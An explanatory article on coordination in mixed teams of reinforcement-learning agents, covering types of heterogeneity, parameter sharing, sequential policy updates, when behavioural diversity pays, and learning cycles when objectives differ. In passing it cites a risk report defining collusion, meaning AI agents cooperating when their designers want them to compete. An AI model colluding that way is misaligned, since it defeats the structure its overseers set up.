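# Coordination in mixed teams of AI agents, and whether results from homogeneous teams carry over

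## What makes a team of agents mixed

A multi-agent system is a group of programs or robots that each take in information and choose their own actions in an environment they all affect. It is a team when its members work towards a common result. Much of what computer scientists know about how such teams learn to coordinate comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error to increase a numerical score, the reward. Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that most of this work concerns homogeneous teams, whose members are alike. A mixed team ("heterogeneous team" in the literature) has members that differ in their sensors, capabilities, policies or objectives. Drones and ground vehicles that watch a forest for fires make up a mixed team, and so do language models from several companies working on one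 task. Whether findings about homogeneous teams hold for mixed ones depends on how the members differ, and "heterogeneous" covers several largely unrelated kinds of difference.

### A search team as a game

Suppose three machines search a collapsed building for survivors. One is a drone with a camera, another is a ground robot with an arm that can lift rubble, and the third is a small crawler with a microphone. A different company built the crawler, trained it separately, and rewarded it for saving battery charge as well as for finding people.

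The general model for such a situation is the partially observable stochastic game. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a list of seven items:

$$\langle S, N, \{A_i\}, P, \{R_i\}, \{\Omega_i\}, \{O_i\} \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of states. A state is a complete description of the scene at one moment, including the positions of the robots, rubble and survivors and the charge in each battery. $N$ is the number of agents, here three, and the subscript $i$ refers to one of them. $A_i$ is the set of actions available to agent $i$, so the drone's set contains "climb" and the ground robot's contains "lift". All agents act at once, and $P$ gives the probability that their joint action turns one state into another. For example, the beam may come free or it may slip. $\Omega_i$ is the set of observations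 that agent $i$ can receive, and $O_i$ gives the probability of each observation, given the state and the agent's action. The drone receives images and the crawler receives sounds, but neither receives the state itself, so the game is only partially observable. $R_i$ is agent $i$'s reward for each step.

A policy, $\pi_i$, is the rule by which agent $i$ turns what it has observed into an action. In the general form that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives, the policy depends on the agent's whole record of past observations and actions; many papers simplify this to the latest observation. Each agent tries to raise its expected return, which *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) defines as

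$$U_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_{i,0} + \gamma\, r_{i,1} + \gamma^2\, r_{i,2} + \cdots \right]$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is the reward that $R_i$ pays agent $i$ at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over chance, and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below one, makes early reward count for more than late reward. The policy is not among the seven items. The game describes the task, and it has no entry for who trained an agent or with which partners. That history matters only through the policy it leaves behind.

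A small change in $R_i$ can change what an agent does. Suppose every agent receives a reward of 10 for each survivor found, and the crawler alone loses 1 for each unit of charge it spends. A detour into the basement would use 4 units of the crawler's charge and has a one in three chance of finding a survivor. The detour is worth about 3.3 to the drone and the ground robot but about −0.7 to the crawler, so a crawler that maximises its own return stays upstairs even if its sensors, motors and learning all work properly. If all three agents had the same reward function, the game would be a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), a special case that can represent only cooperation and that most of the cooperative literature uses.

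A change of notation can also move a difference between agents from one symbol to another. *Rational Policy Gradient*, like many papers, assumes identical action sets for ease of notation and claims no loss of generality. One can always make the sets match by giving the drone a "lift" action that does nothing, but this only moves the difference into $P$, because "lift" still shifts a beam when the ground robot does it. A statement that agents have "the same action space" may therefore reflect the notation more than what the robots can do.

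### Five types of difference

Hu and colleagues work through the functions in the game one by one and arrive at five types of heterogeneity.

| Type | Two agents differ in this way if | In the search team |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | their observation sets differ, or some state gives them different chances of an observation | the drone receives images, the crawler sounds |
| Response transition | their own state sets differ, or the same circumstances change their own states differently | a gust pushes the drone and leaves the ground robot in place |
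| Effect transition | their own state or action sets differ, or the same behaviour changes the rest of the world differently | the arm clears a passage that the drone cannot clear |
| Objective | some state and joint action give them different rewards | only the crawler loses reward for spending charge |
| Policy | their observation or action sets differ, or the same observation leads to different action probabilities | at a blocked door one robot backs away and another waits |

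Of the two "transition" types, response is how the world affects the agent, and effect is how the agent affects the world. To show the types separately, Hu and colleagues built a small simulation in which two groups of two agents move to landmarks, and changed one thing at a time between the groups. They first shuffled the order of the observations, then altered top speed (response), made one group repel nearby objects while the other attracted them (effect), and assigned different landmarks.

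These definitions set a very low bar. A single state in which two cameras return slightly different pictures is enough to make a pair heterogeneous, and by that standard almost no real team is homogeneous. Hu and colleagues therefore add a measure of degree:

$$d_{ij} = \int D\left[F_i(\cdot|x),\, F_j(\cdot|x)\right] p(x)\, dx$$

Here $F$ is the function being compared, $D$ is a distance between two probability distributions, and $p(x)$ weights each situation $x$ by how often it comes up. Two drones that differ only in a situation they never encounter have a distance of zero. In the landmark simulation, the measure identified the intended difference each time.

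The types also overlap. Under the definition in the table, two agents with different action sets are already policy-heterogeneous, so the drone and the ground robot qualify even before they have learned anything. Differences in communication count as differences in observation, on the argument that messages also give an agent information about the world. If the crawler cannot decode the drone's radio messages, for example, that is a difference in what it observes. The scheme leaves out some differences, such as how often an agent makes decisions and how much computing power it has.

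### Built differently, or behaving differently

The literature calls a team "heterogeneous" whether its agents differ before training or come to differ through it. A drone and a ground robot differ from the start, while two identical drones may come to differ when one learns to survey from a height and the other to fly down for a closer look.

Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish physical from behavioural heterogeneity. Physical heterogeneity is a difference in hardware or physical constraints. Behavioural heterogeneity means that two agents can act differently on the same input, and the paper divides it further by whether the agents share an objective. Combining these distinctions gives five classes of team, one of which consists of robots with different bodies and the same behavioural model. Agents with different objectives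 can still cooperate. In one of the paper's examples, a robot earns reward only for removing debris while others search, and both jobs contribute to the same rescue.

Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, study only the behavioural kind, in agents with identical capabilities. They define the heterogeneity gain as the best reward a team can reach when its members may behave differently, minus the best it can reach when all must behave alike. Terry and colleagues instead call agents homogeneous if reordering them would not change the game, which requires identical observation sets, action sets and rewards, and a transition function that is symmetric across the agents. The two drones with separate roles are therefore homogeneous under Terry and colleagues' definition but heterogeneous under Amir and colleagues'.

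The definition of a mixed team affects which experiments count as evidence. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) ran a standard learning algorithm on four sets of test games. They describe the agents as homogeneous in every game but one because the agents' observation and action spaces match. One of the games they call homogeneous is a StarCraft battle with a team of three units of one type and five of another, which Hu and colleagues list as a heterogeneous task. Yu's agents, which all shared one network, reached a median win rate of 96.9% in that battle. Some of the evidence labelled "homogeneous" therefore already comes from teams with different types of agent, and it is favourable, at least where the agents share a reward and train together.

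An agent's body also does not determine its behaviour. Hu and colleagues measured agents during training on several StarCraft maps. On an easy map with three unit types, the agents drifted towards the same policy, while on a harder version of that map, the measured differences between agents closely followed their unit types. On maps where all units were identical, the agents still developed different roles.

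In *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose three increasing degrees of difference between language models. Models differ in *state* if they have the same architecture and size but start from different weights, like the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and its instruction-tuned version. They differ in *size* if they belong to one family but have different numbers of parameters, such as 1.7 billion and 4 billion. They differ in *model* if their architectures differ, for instance in the tokenizer that splits text into pieces, as between Qwen and Llama. The ranking is based on how the models are made, and it seems an open question whether their behaviour differs in the same order. Two models with the same architecture but different weights could disagree more about a task than two with different architectures and similar training data.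 The models in the paper exchange answers during training and then work alone, so the paper provides terms for describing mixed teams of language models but no direct evidence about how such teams perform.

### How teams train and how researchers test them

In *parameter sharing*, every agent uses the same neural network as its policy. Each agent inputs its own observation, and training updates the shared weights using experience from all the agents, which makes learning more efficient. Two agents with the same observation have the same action probabilities. Designers can let these probabilities differ by adding each agent's index to its observation, which Terry and colleagues call agent indication. When agents have different numbers of observations or actions, designers pad the shorter lists with zeros to a common length. Sharing can reduce a team's reward when the task calls for distinct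 roles.

*Joint training* means that a team's members learn together, each adapting to the others. The usual form is centralized training with decentralized execution, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the dominant approach to cooperative problems. During training, a second network, the critic, estimates future reward and may use the full state and every agent's actions, $Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$. After training, each agent acts without the critic, using only its own observation, $a_i \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i)$. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the other agents' policies among the information that training may use. At the other extreme, agents also learn separately, which requires fewer assumptions but gives them less information. If one company trained the drone and the ground robot together, each could learn where the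 other tends to go, whereas the crawler learned with different partners or none.

In cooperative *self-play*, an agent is tested with the partners it trained with. *Cross-play* pairs agent 1 from training run $A$ with agent 2 from run $B$ and measures their return, $U(\pi_1^A, \pi_2^B)$. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) explains that the two scores can differ because self-play often produces arbitrary conventions that work only among agents from the same run. In an example from *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), robots that meet head-on learn to swerve left in some runs and right in others, so they crash half the time with partners from another run. These robots can have the same body, reward and learning algorithm, so cross-play isolates a difference in policy that comes from training history alone.

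### Two statements of the problem

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) set out a research programme on how machines and people can find joint gains. They order situations by how far interests coincide, from pure common interest, where whatever helps one agent helps the others, to pure conflict. Mixed motives lie between the two, and the crawler's battery term puts the search team there. Dafoe and colleagues expect much of the research to stay with pure common interest, but argue that work on mixed motives is also needed, because problems of trust, deception and commitment arise only when interests diverge. They also consider agents of different makes, asking whether a self-driving car could communicate well enough with another brand's driving software for the two to travel safely in close convoy.

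*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines miscoordination as a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, and conflict as a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. Two agents that each want to win the same prize count as having different goals, because their goals are symmetric but not identical. A third category, collusion, covers agents that cooperate although their designers want them to compete. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, whereas greater capability may make conflict worse. If they are right, advances in AI will affect findings about the drone and the ground robot differently from findings about the crawler.

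Hammond and colleagues also explain why an agent's training partners matter even when all the agents share a goal. In a two-player contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does, so a designer can prepare an agent without knowing whom it will face. Cooperation offers no such guarantee, because there may be several good joint plans, and agents following different ones can fail to coordinate. To demonstrate this, they fine-tuned one language model on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles, which require drivers to pull right, and another on Indian rules, which require them to pull left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the models without this training. Fine-tuning can itself impair a model, so a pair fine-tuned on the same country's rules would have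 been a better comparison, but the higher failure rate is consistent with their argument.

### What a homogeneous-team result assumes

The study by Yu and colleagues gives a typical and strong result for homogeneous teams. Their simple method matched or beat more specialised ones in most of the games. The result depends on three assumptions: the agents have the same observation and action spaces (with the one exception already mentioned), the whole team shares one reward, and the agents train together, so each is tested with the partners it trained with.

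The search team breaks all three assumptions, but a team can also break just one. A drone and a ground robot from the same maker, trained together on one reward, break only the assumption of equal spaces. Two copies of a drone from separate training runs break only the assumption of joint training. Identical crawlers that train side by side for rival owners break only the assumption of a shared reward. Evidence about one of these teams may not apply to the others, so it is important to establish which of the three assumptions any proof, simulation or field trial relaxed.

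## Proofs for teams that share one reward

Researchers who prove theorems about mixed teams usually keep the shared reward and joint training, and drop only the requirement that agents have the same actions or follow the same policy. Because the agents share one reward, a proof can measure improvement by a single number, the team's expected return $J$. Under these assumptions, much carries over from homogeneous teams, including a guarantee that training never lowers $J$. But the guarantee doesn't cover differences in what agents sense, and the team can still end up with a return far below the best it could achieve.

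### The cost of one policy for all

*Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba and colleagues, 2023) describes a small game in which parameter sharing fails badly. Each of $n$ agents, where $n$ is even, chooses action 0 or action 1 once, without observing anything. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents all choose one action and the second half all choose the other, and 0 otherwise. If the agents have separate policies, the first half can always choose 0 and the second half always choose 1, so the team earns 1 every time.

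Now suppose that one network supplies every agent's policy. No agent observes anything that sets it apart, so each chooses 0 with the same probability $\theta$, independently of the others. Two combinations win, and each comes up with probability $\theta^{n/2}(1-\theta)^{n/2}$, so the expected return is

$$J(\theta) = 2\,\theta^{n/2}(1-\theta)^{n/2}$$

The product $\theta(1-\theta)$ is largest at $\theta = \tfrac12$, so the best shared policy is a fair coin, which earns $2/2^n$. Two agents earn 1/2, half of what separate policies would earn. Four earn 1/8, and ten earn about 0.002. *Heterogeneous-Agent Mirror Learning* (Kuba, Feng and colleagues, 2022) calls this the "trap of homogeneity".

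The loss grows so fast partly because few even splits earn the reward. With four agents, only two of the six do. If every even split did, the shared coin would give an expected reward of 6/16, or 0.375, with four agents and about 0.25 with ten. So the example proves that sharing can be exponentially bad, but it is a poor guide to how much reward sharing usually loses.

The agents in this game are also identical except for the side they need to take. *Improving Global Parameter-sharing in Physically Heterogeneous Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contains a related proof for a team with physical differences, where one group of agents can take every action the other group can, plus some others. If both groups must use the same action probabilities, the loss again grows exponentially with the number of agents.

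In Zhong's game, the loss disappears once each agent's input includes its own index. "Choose 0 if your index is at most $n/2$, otherwise choose 1" is a single policy that every agent can run, and it earns 1. Terry and colleagues prove the general version for agent indication. Because two agents with different indices can never receive the same input, one shared policy can reproduce any set of separate ones. When agent $i$ observes $\omega$, the shared policy acts as that agent's own policy would:

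$$\pi\big((\omega, i), a\big) = \pi_i(\omega, a)$$

If the separate policies were optimal, so is the shared one. With padding, the result also covers agents with different numbers of actions.

Terry and colleagues call this a proof of "convergence to optimal policies", which overstates the result. They prove only that a suitable shared policy exists, and training may well fail to find it. In experiments for *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (2021), indiscriminate sharing seemed to make learning harder because agents interfered with one another's learning. The remedy was to group similar agents and share parameters only within each group. Zhong and colleagues argue that if agents have different abilities or goals, the interference persists even when each agent's index is part of its input. The exponential counterexample no longer applies once the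 input includes the index, so the case against a shared network then depends on how well the network learns.

### When both agents improve at once

Separate policies bring a problem of their own, which Zhong and colleagues illustrate with two agents and the following shared reward.

| | Agent 2 plays 0 | Agent 2 plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays 0** | 0 | 2 |
| **Agent 1 plays 1** | 2 | −1 |

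Let $p$ be the probability that an agent's partner plays 0. Playing 0 earns $2(1-p)$ on average, and playing 1 earns $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$. The two are equal at $p = 0.6$, and action 1 is the better reply when $p$ is higher.

Suppose both agents start by playing 0 with probability 0.7, for an expected reward of 0.75. Each calculates an expected reward of 0.6 for action 0 and 1.1 for action 1, so each switches entirely to action 1. The team now earns −1, the worst outcome in the table. Each agent's calculation was correct for its partner's old policy, but the partner changed policy in the same step. From (1, 1), each finds that 0 is the better reply, so both switch and the team earns 0. From (0, 0), both switch back. If they continue this way, they alternate between these two bad outcomes and never reach the reward of 2.

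Step size matters here. In another example from Zhong and colleagues, two agents choose real numbers $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the team earns their product. The agents start at $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = -1$, which earns −1, and both follow the slope of the reward at the same time. With a step size of 0.5, they move to 0.5 and −0.5 and earn −0.25, an improvement. With a step size of 3, they overshoot to −2 and 2 and earn −4. Taking small steps may therefore avoid the problem, but it also slows learning.

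Kuba and colleagues call the two-action game the "trap of heterogeneity" because the problem arises for agents with separate policies. The name is a little misleading in the context of mixed teams, since the two agents have the same actions and reward, start from the same policy, and could swap places without changing the game. The problem arises because the agents learn at the same time, so mixed teams face it, as do homogeneous teams with separate policies. Sharing a policy would not solve it either, since the highest expected reward a shared policy can achieve is 0.8, by playing 0 with probability 0.6.

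### Updating one agent at a time

The remedy is for agents to take turns updating their policies. If agent 1 switches to action 1 first, agent 2 can calculate its reply to the new policy. Action 0 now earns 2 and action 1 earns −1, so agent 2 plays action 0. The team reaches the best outcome in a single round.

To extend this idea to games with many states and agents, Zhong and colleagues use a result called the advantage decomposition lemma. Let $V(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$ if all agents follow their current policies. Let $Q(s, a^1, \dots, a^n)$ be the expected return if they first take the joint action $(a^1, \dots, a^n)$ and follow their policies afterwards. The difference, $A = Q - V$, is the advantage of that joint action, or how much better it is than carrying on as usual. One can also fix the actions of only the first $m$ agents and average over what the rest would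 currently do, which gives $Q^{1:m}$. Agent $m$'s own advantage, given what the agents before it have chosen, is

$$A^m(s, a^{1:m-1}, a^m) = Q^{1:m}(s, a^{1:m}) - Q^{1:m-1}(s, a^{1:m-1})$$

According to the lemma, these individual advantages add up to the advantage of the joint action:

$$A(s, a^{1:n}) = \sum_{m=1}^{n} A^m(s, a^{1:m-1}, a^m)$$

The proof takes one line, because every intermediate $Q$ appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving only $Q - V$. The lemma therefore holds for any order of agents. Unlike some other ways of dividing credit within a team, it does not assume that the team's value function breaks up in a convenient way.

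In the two-action game with both agents at 0.7, $V$ is 0.75. Fixing agent 1's action at 1 raises the expected reward to 1.1, an advantage of 0.35. If agent 2 then plays 0, the reward rises from 1.1 to 2, an advantage of 0.9. The two advantages add up to 1.25, which equals 2 − 0.75. If agent 2 also played 1, its advantage would be −1 − 1.1 = −2.1. But when both agents update at once, agent 2 assigns action 1 an advantage of +0.35, because it still averages over agent 1's old policy.

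With many states there is a further complication. The agents measure advantages under their old policies, but new policies will take them to different states, where the old measurements may be a poor guide. The algorithm therefore penalises large changes. Each round goes as follows:

1. Compute the advantage of every joint action in every state, and let $\epsilon$ be the largest in absolute value.
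2. Put the agents in a random order.
3. Let each agent in turn choose the policy that maximises $L^m - C\,D^m$, taking account of the new policies of the agents before it.

Here $L^m$ is the average advantage of agent $m$'s candidate policy, given those new policies. $D^m$ measures how far the candidate is from the agent's old policy, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them in the state where they differ most. The weight on the penalty is $C = 4\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

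Zhong and colleagues prove that the new return satisfies

$$J(\text{new}) \;\ge\; J(\text{old}) + \sum_{m=1}^{n} \left[ L^m - C\,D^m \right]$$

An agent can make its own term zero by keeping its old policy. Each agent picks the policy that maximizes its term, so no term is negative and the return never falls from one round to the next.

The same property leads to a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no single agent gains by changing its own policy alone. The return never falls and cannot exceed a ceiling set by the largest possible reward, so it must approach a limit. Suppose the policies kept returning close to a point that was not an equilibrium. Some agent could then gain by changing its policy, and because the order is random, that agent would go first again and again. The penalty is flat at zero change, so a small enough move towards the better policy would raise the return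 by more than the penalty, and the return would eventually pass its limit. Every point that the policies keep approaching must therefore be a Nash equilibrium, though the policies need not settle on a single one.

These arguments don't require the agents to have the same actions or to affect the world in the same way. They hold for a drone and a ground robot just as they do for two drones, provided the robots share a reward, train together and both see the full state.

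### How far the guarantees reach

The algorithm in the proof is impractical. With a discount factor of 0.99, $C$ is 39,600 times the largest advantage, so the penalty would permit only tiny policy changes. Zhong and colleagues derive two practical versions. HATRPO caps the average change in each agent's policy, and HAPPO removes the incentive for large changes by clipping the objective.

Kuba and colleagues' theory of mirror learning narrows the gap between proof and practice by extending the guarantees to a family of algorithms that includes HATRPO and HAPPO. In this family, the penalty can take any form that is never negative and that has zero value and zero slope when an agent keeps its policy. The theorem still assumes that each agent maximises its objective exactly, using true advantages. Real programs take a few gradient steps using estimates from a sample, so the proof does not rule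 out a fall in return during training.

Zhong and colleagues write that any method in the family "solves the cooperative MARL problem" (MARL is multi-agent reinforcement learning). Solving here means reaching a Nash equilibrium, which can be far worse than the best outcome. Suppose two robots can lift a beam only together. They earn 10 if both lift, 1 if both search elsewhere, and 0 if one lifts while the other searches. If both are searching, neither gains by switching alone, because lifting alone earns 0. This is an equilibrium with a tenth of the best reward, and an algorithm that changes one policy at a time will leave the robots there. If lifting together earned 1,000, the equilibrium would remain, with a thousandth of the best reward. The robots would learn to lift together only if each already lifted often enough for the other to notice the benefit.

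Full observability is a more serious restriction for mixed teams. In the proofs, every agent's policy takes the complete state $s$ as its input, so the drone with its camera and the crawler with its microphone would both have to know the position of every robot and survivor. The theorem therefore covers agents that move or affect the world differently, but not agents that sense different things, even though sensing is one of the most common ways agents differ.

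Zhong and colleagues make the assumption because the partially observed problem is intractable. They cite a 2002 proof by Bernstein and colleagues that this problem with a shared reward, called a Dec-POMDP, is NEXP-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and it rules out any method that is both exact and fast on every instance. The number of possible policies illustrates the difficulty. An agent that sees the full state can ignore the past, but one that sees only part of it may need its whole history of observations. If it receives one of two signals before each of five actions, it can encounter 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 different histories. With two actions available after each history, it has $2^{62}$ deterministic policies, or about 4.6 billion billion, and the team has to find a combination of policies, one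 for each agent, that works well together.

This result applies to the general class of problems, which includes both homogeneous and mixed teams, so it is not evidence that differences between agents make coordination harder. It also concerns the worst case, and many practical problems may be much easier. Zhong and colleagues' programs give each agent either a memory of past observations or only the current observation. These programs do well in partially observed simulations, but the theorem behind them does not apply there.

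The proofs also rely on joint training, since each agent must account for the changes its teammates have just made. Agents from separate training runs can fail to coordinate even if each run reached the best possible equilibrium, as the two-action game shows. When both agents start from 0.7, whichever goes first ends up playing 1 and the other ends up playing 0. Suppose agent 1 goes first in one run and agent 2 goes first in another. Both teams reach the maximum reward of 2. But if agent 1 from the first run is paired with agent 2 from the second, both play 1 and earn −1, while the remaining two agents both play 0 and earn 0.

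The proofs also depend on all the agents sharing a single $J$. If the crawler has its own reward for saving battery charge, an update that raises its return can lower the other agents' returns, so the argument that the return never falls no longer holds for the team.

### When different behaviour pays

Zhong's first game rewards agents for acting differently, but many tasks do not. Amir and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of task by proving when the heterogeneity gain is positive and when it is zero.

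In their model, $N$ agents divide their effort among $M$ tasks, once. Agent $i$ puts effort $r_{ij}$ into task $j$, and its efforts add up to at most 1. An *inner aggregator* $T_j$ turns the agents' efforts on task $j$ into a score for that task, and an *outer aggregator* $U$ combines the scores into the team's reward:

$$R = U\big(T_1(r_{11}, \dots, r_{N1}),\; \dots,\; T_M(r_{1M}, \dots, r_{NM})\big)$$

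The sum, average, maximum and minimum are familiar aggregators. For each, the order of the inputs does not matter, and more effort never lowers the result.

Two robots search two rooms, and each has one unit of effort to divide between the rooms. A room's score is the larger of the two efforts spent on it, as when one thorough search is worth more than two hasty ones. The team's reward is the lower of the two rooms' scores, so neglecting either room lowers the reward. The inner aggregator is the maximum and the outer one is the minimum. If the robots must behave alike, each spends $c$ on the first room and $1-c$ on the second. The scores are then $c$ and $1-c$, so the reward is at most 1/2. If the robots may differ, each can spend all its effort on a different room, which makes both scores and the reward 1. The heterogeneity gain is $1 - 1/2 = 1/2$. With $M$ tasks and at least as many agents,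 it is $(M-1)/M$.

If each robot must commit to one room, the gain rises to 1, since two robots that behave alike leave a room unsearched and earn nothing. This is the same game as Zhong's for two agents, but there the shared policy earned 1/2. The results differ because Zhong and colleagues count agents as alike if they have the same action probabilities, even if they act differently by chance, while Amir and colleagues count them as alike only if they actually make the same efforts.

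The general theorems depend on whether an aggregator gives higher values to even or uneven inputs. A function is *Schur-convex* if, for a fixed total, its value never falls when the inputs become more uneven. It is *Schur-concave* if its value never falls when they become more even. Unevenness is formally defined by comparing the largest input, then the sum of the two largest, and so on. For two robots that spend a total effort of 1 on a task, some common aggregators behave as follows.

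| Aggregator | Efforts 1 and 0 | Efforts 0.7 and 0.3 | Efforts 0.5 and 0.5 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Schur-convex |
| Sum of squares | 1 | 0.58 | 0.5 | Schur-convex |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | both |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Schur-concave |

Amir and colleagues prove that the gain is positive if every inner aggregator is strictly Schur-convex and the outer one rises whenever any single score rises. The only exception is a task where the best uniform plan already puts everyone on one job. To see why, start from the best plan in which all agents behave alike, and suppose it spreads effort over several tasks. Keep the total effort on each task the same, but reassign it so that as many agents as possible work on one task only. The efforts on a task become more uneven, so no score falls and at least one rises, and the team earns more. (The theorem does not cover the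 example with the two rooms, because a minimum need not rise when only one score does. There the direct calculation is needed.)

If the inner aggregators are Schur-concave, however, the gain is zero, because replacing each agent's effort on a task with the team's average never lowers a score, whatever the plan. Suppose the two robots now clear two piles of rubble. Each pile's score is the average of their efforts on it, and the reward is again the lower score. The robots score 1/2 on both piles whether they each divide their time equally or take one pile each. The sum and the average are Schur-concave as well as Schur-convex, so specialisation brings no benefit when contributions add up and agents can divide their effort freely.

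Amir and colleagues find the same result in a version of the Colonel Blotto game, in which allied commanders spread troops over several battlefields against a fixed opponent. Only the total on each battlefield counts, so commanders with different plans do no better than commanders with the same plan. If troops under different commanders fought less effectively together, the inner aggregator would become strictly Schur-convex, and commanders would do better by specialising unless the best plan sent everyone to one battlefield.

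The outer aggregator has the opposite effect. If the task scores always add up to the same total and the outer aggregator is strictly Schur-convex, the gain from different behaviour is zero, because the best plan is to put all effort into one task, and identical agents can do that. Different behaviour therefore helps most when each task needs one committed agent and the team needs every task done.

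Between these extremes the gain can change gradually. Amir and colleagues study an inner aggregator with a parameter $t$ that turns it from the average, at $t = 0$, towards the maximum as $t$ grows. For two agents and two tasks, with an outer aggregator that is the average or favours even scores, they prove that the gain is at least

$$\frac{e^t}{e^t + 1} - \frac{1}{2}$$

which is about 0.23 at $t = 1$ and 0.49 at $t = 5$.

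The zero-gain theorem also depends on effort being divisible. If each robot must choose one pile of rubble for the whole shift, two robots earn 0 if they behave alike and 1/2 if they split up, even though their contributions still add up. This version may be more realistic for robots that can be in only one place at a time.

A positive gain does not by itself count against a shared network. In one simulation, Amir and colleagues gave agents with a shared network a sensor for detecting one another, and the gain shrank as the sensor's range grew. The agents used what they sensed to head for different goals. Like the index in Zhong's game, the sensor let agents with the same policy act differently.

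All of these theorems assume that agents have equal abilities. An hour of one agent's effort on a task is worth as much as an hour of another's, so the order of the inputs does not matter. The theorems therefore do not carry over to a team whose members can do different things. Suppose the two piles of rubble are replaced by a roof that only the drone can inspect and a passage that only the ground robot can clear, with the average and the minimum still as aggregators. If both robots divide their time equally, half of each robot's effort is wasted and each task scores 1/4. If each robot does only the job it can do, each task scores 1/2. The gain is 1/4, whereas the theorem for equal agents gives zero.

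Amir and colleagues accept this limit, and remark that agents with different abilities often trivially need to behave differently. They leave open when different behaviour is worthwhile because of how agents move and act on the world, rather than because of how the team earns its reward.

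## Proofs and counterexamples when objectives differ

When a team shares one reward, a suitable update by any agent raises the team's return $J$ or leaves it unchanged. When the agents have different rewards, an update that raises one agent's return can lower another's. Learning may then cycle, or settle on an outcome that is much better for some agents than for others. Some guarantees still hold, but they depend on how the rewards are related.

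### The step that fails

Suppose agent 1 has return $J_1$ and agent 2 has return $J_2$. The lower bound that Zhong and colleagues prove for sequential updates holds for any reward function, so one can write it for agent 1's reward alone:

$$J_1(\text{new}) \ge J_1(\text{old}) + \left[L_1^1 - C_1 D^1\right] + \left[L_1^2 - C_1 D^2\right]$$

Here $L_1^m$ is the average advantage of agent $m$'s new policy, measured in agent 1's reward. Agent 1 chooses its policy to maximise the first bracket, so that bracket cannot be negative. But agent 2 maximises $L_2^2 - C_2 D^2$, which uses its own reward, so the second bracket can be negative. With a shared reward, $L_1^2$ and $L_2^2$ are equal, so the second bracket cannot be negative either.

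In matching pennies, every update that helps one agent hurts the other. Suppose the crawler and the drone each choose room A or room B. The crawler needs the drone nearby to relay its radio signal, so it earns 1 if they choose the same room and loses 1 if they don't. The drone's owner wants it to search alone, so the drone's rewards are the reverse. Both start in room A. The drone moves to B, the crawler follows, the drone goes back to A, and the crawler follows again. Each update raises one agent's reward by 2 and lowers the other's by 2, and after four updates both agents are back in room A. No quantity that depends only on the agents' policies can rise with every update, because it would have to be higher at the end of this cycle than at the start, even though the policies are the same.

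The only Nash equilibrium is for each agent to pick a room at random with equal probability. Smaller steps do not necessarily take the agents there. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2013) studies two agents with two actions each, where each agent continuously adjusts its probabilities in the direction that raises its own reward. Let $u$ be the change in agent 1's preference for A over B as agent 2 goes from never choosing A to always choosing it, and let $u'$ be the same number for agent 2. The crawler's preference goes from −2 to 2, so $u = 4$, while the drone's goes from 2 to −2, so $u' = -4$. If $uu'$ is negative and both agents randomise at the equilibrium, the probabilities can circle it forever. This can happen even if the agents' rewards are not exact opposites. In a team with a shared reward, $u = u'$, so $uu'$ is never negative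 and this kind of cycle is impossible. Even when the probabilities cycle, the agents' average rewards converge to those of a Nash equilibrium.

When agents update with a fixed step size, the order of their updates matters. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) studies this in zero-sum games, where one agent's gain is the other's loss. Agents that update simultaneously drift away from the equilibrium, while agents that take turns circle it at a roughly constant distance. Taking turns solved the problem for agents with a shared reward, but here it only keeps them from drifting further away.

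Differences in learning speed or memory can also affect the cycle. In matching pennies, *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates* (2019) shows that unequal learning speeds stretch the agents' path but do not move the equilibrium. According to *Global Behavior of Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Games with Memory Asymmetry* (2024), agents without memory cycle in this game, but when their memories are unequal, one agent's strategy converges to the equilibrium from any starting point.

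### How often learning settles

Matching pennies is an extreme case. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) examines what is typical by analysing two-player games with random payoffs. Each player has $n$ actions, and the players take turns switching to their best reply. In a pure Nash equilibrium, neither player randomises.

| | Identical payoffs | Independent payoffs |
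|---|---|---|
| Average number of pure Nash equilibria | $n^2/(2n-1)$, or about 50 for $n = 100$ | 1 |
| Where play ends | always at a pure equilibrium | at a pure equilibrium or in a longer cycle |
| Length of the longest cycle | no cycles other than equilibria | grows like $\sqrt{n}$ |

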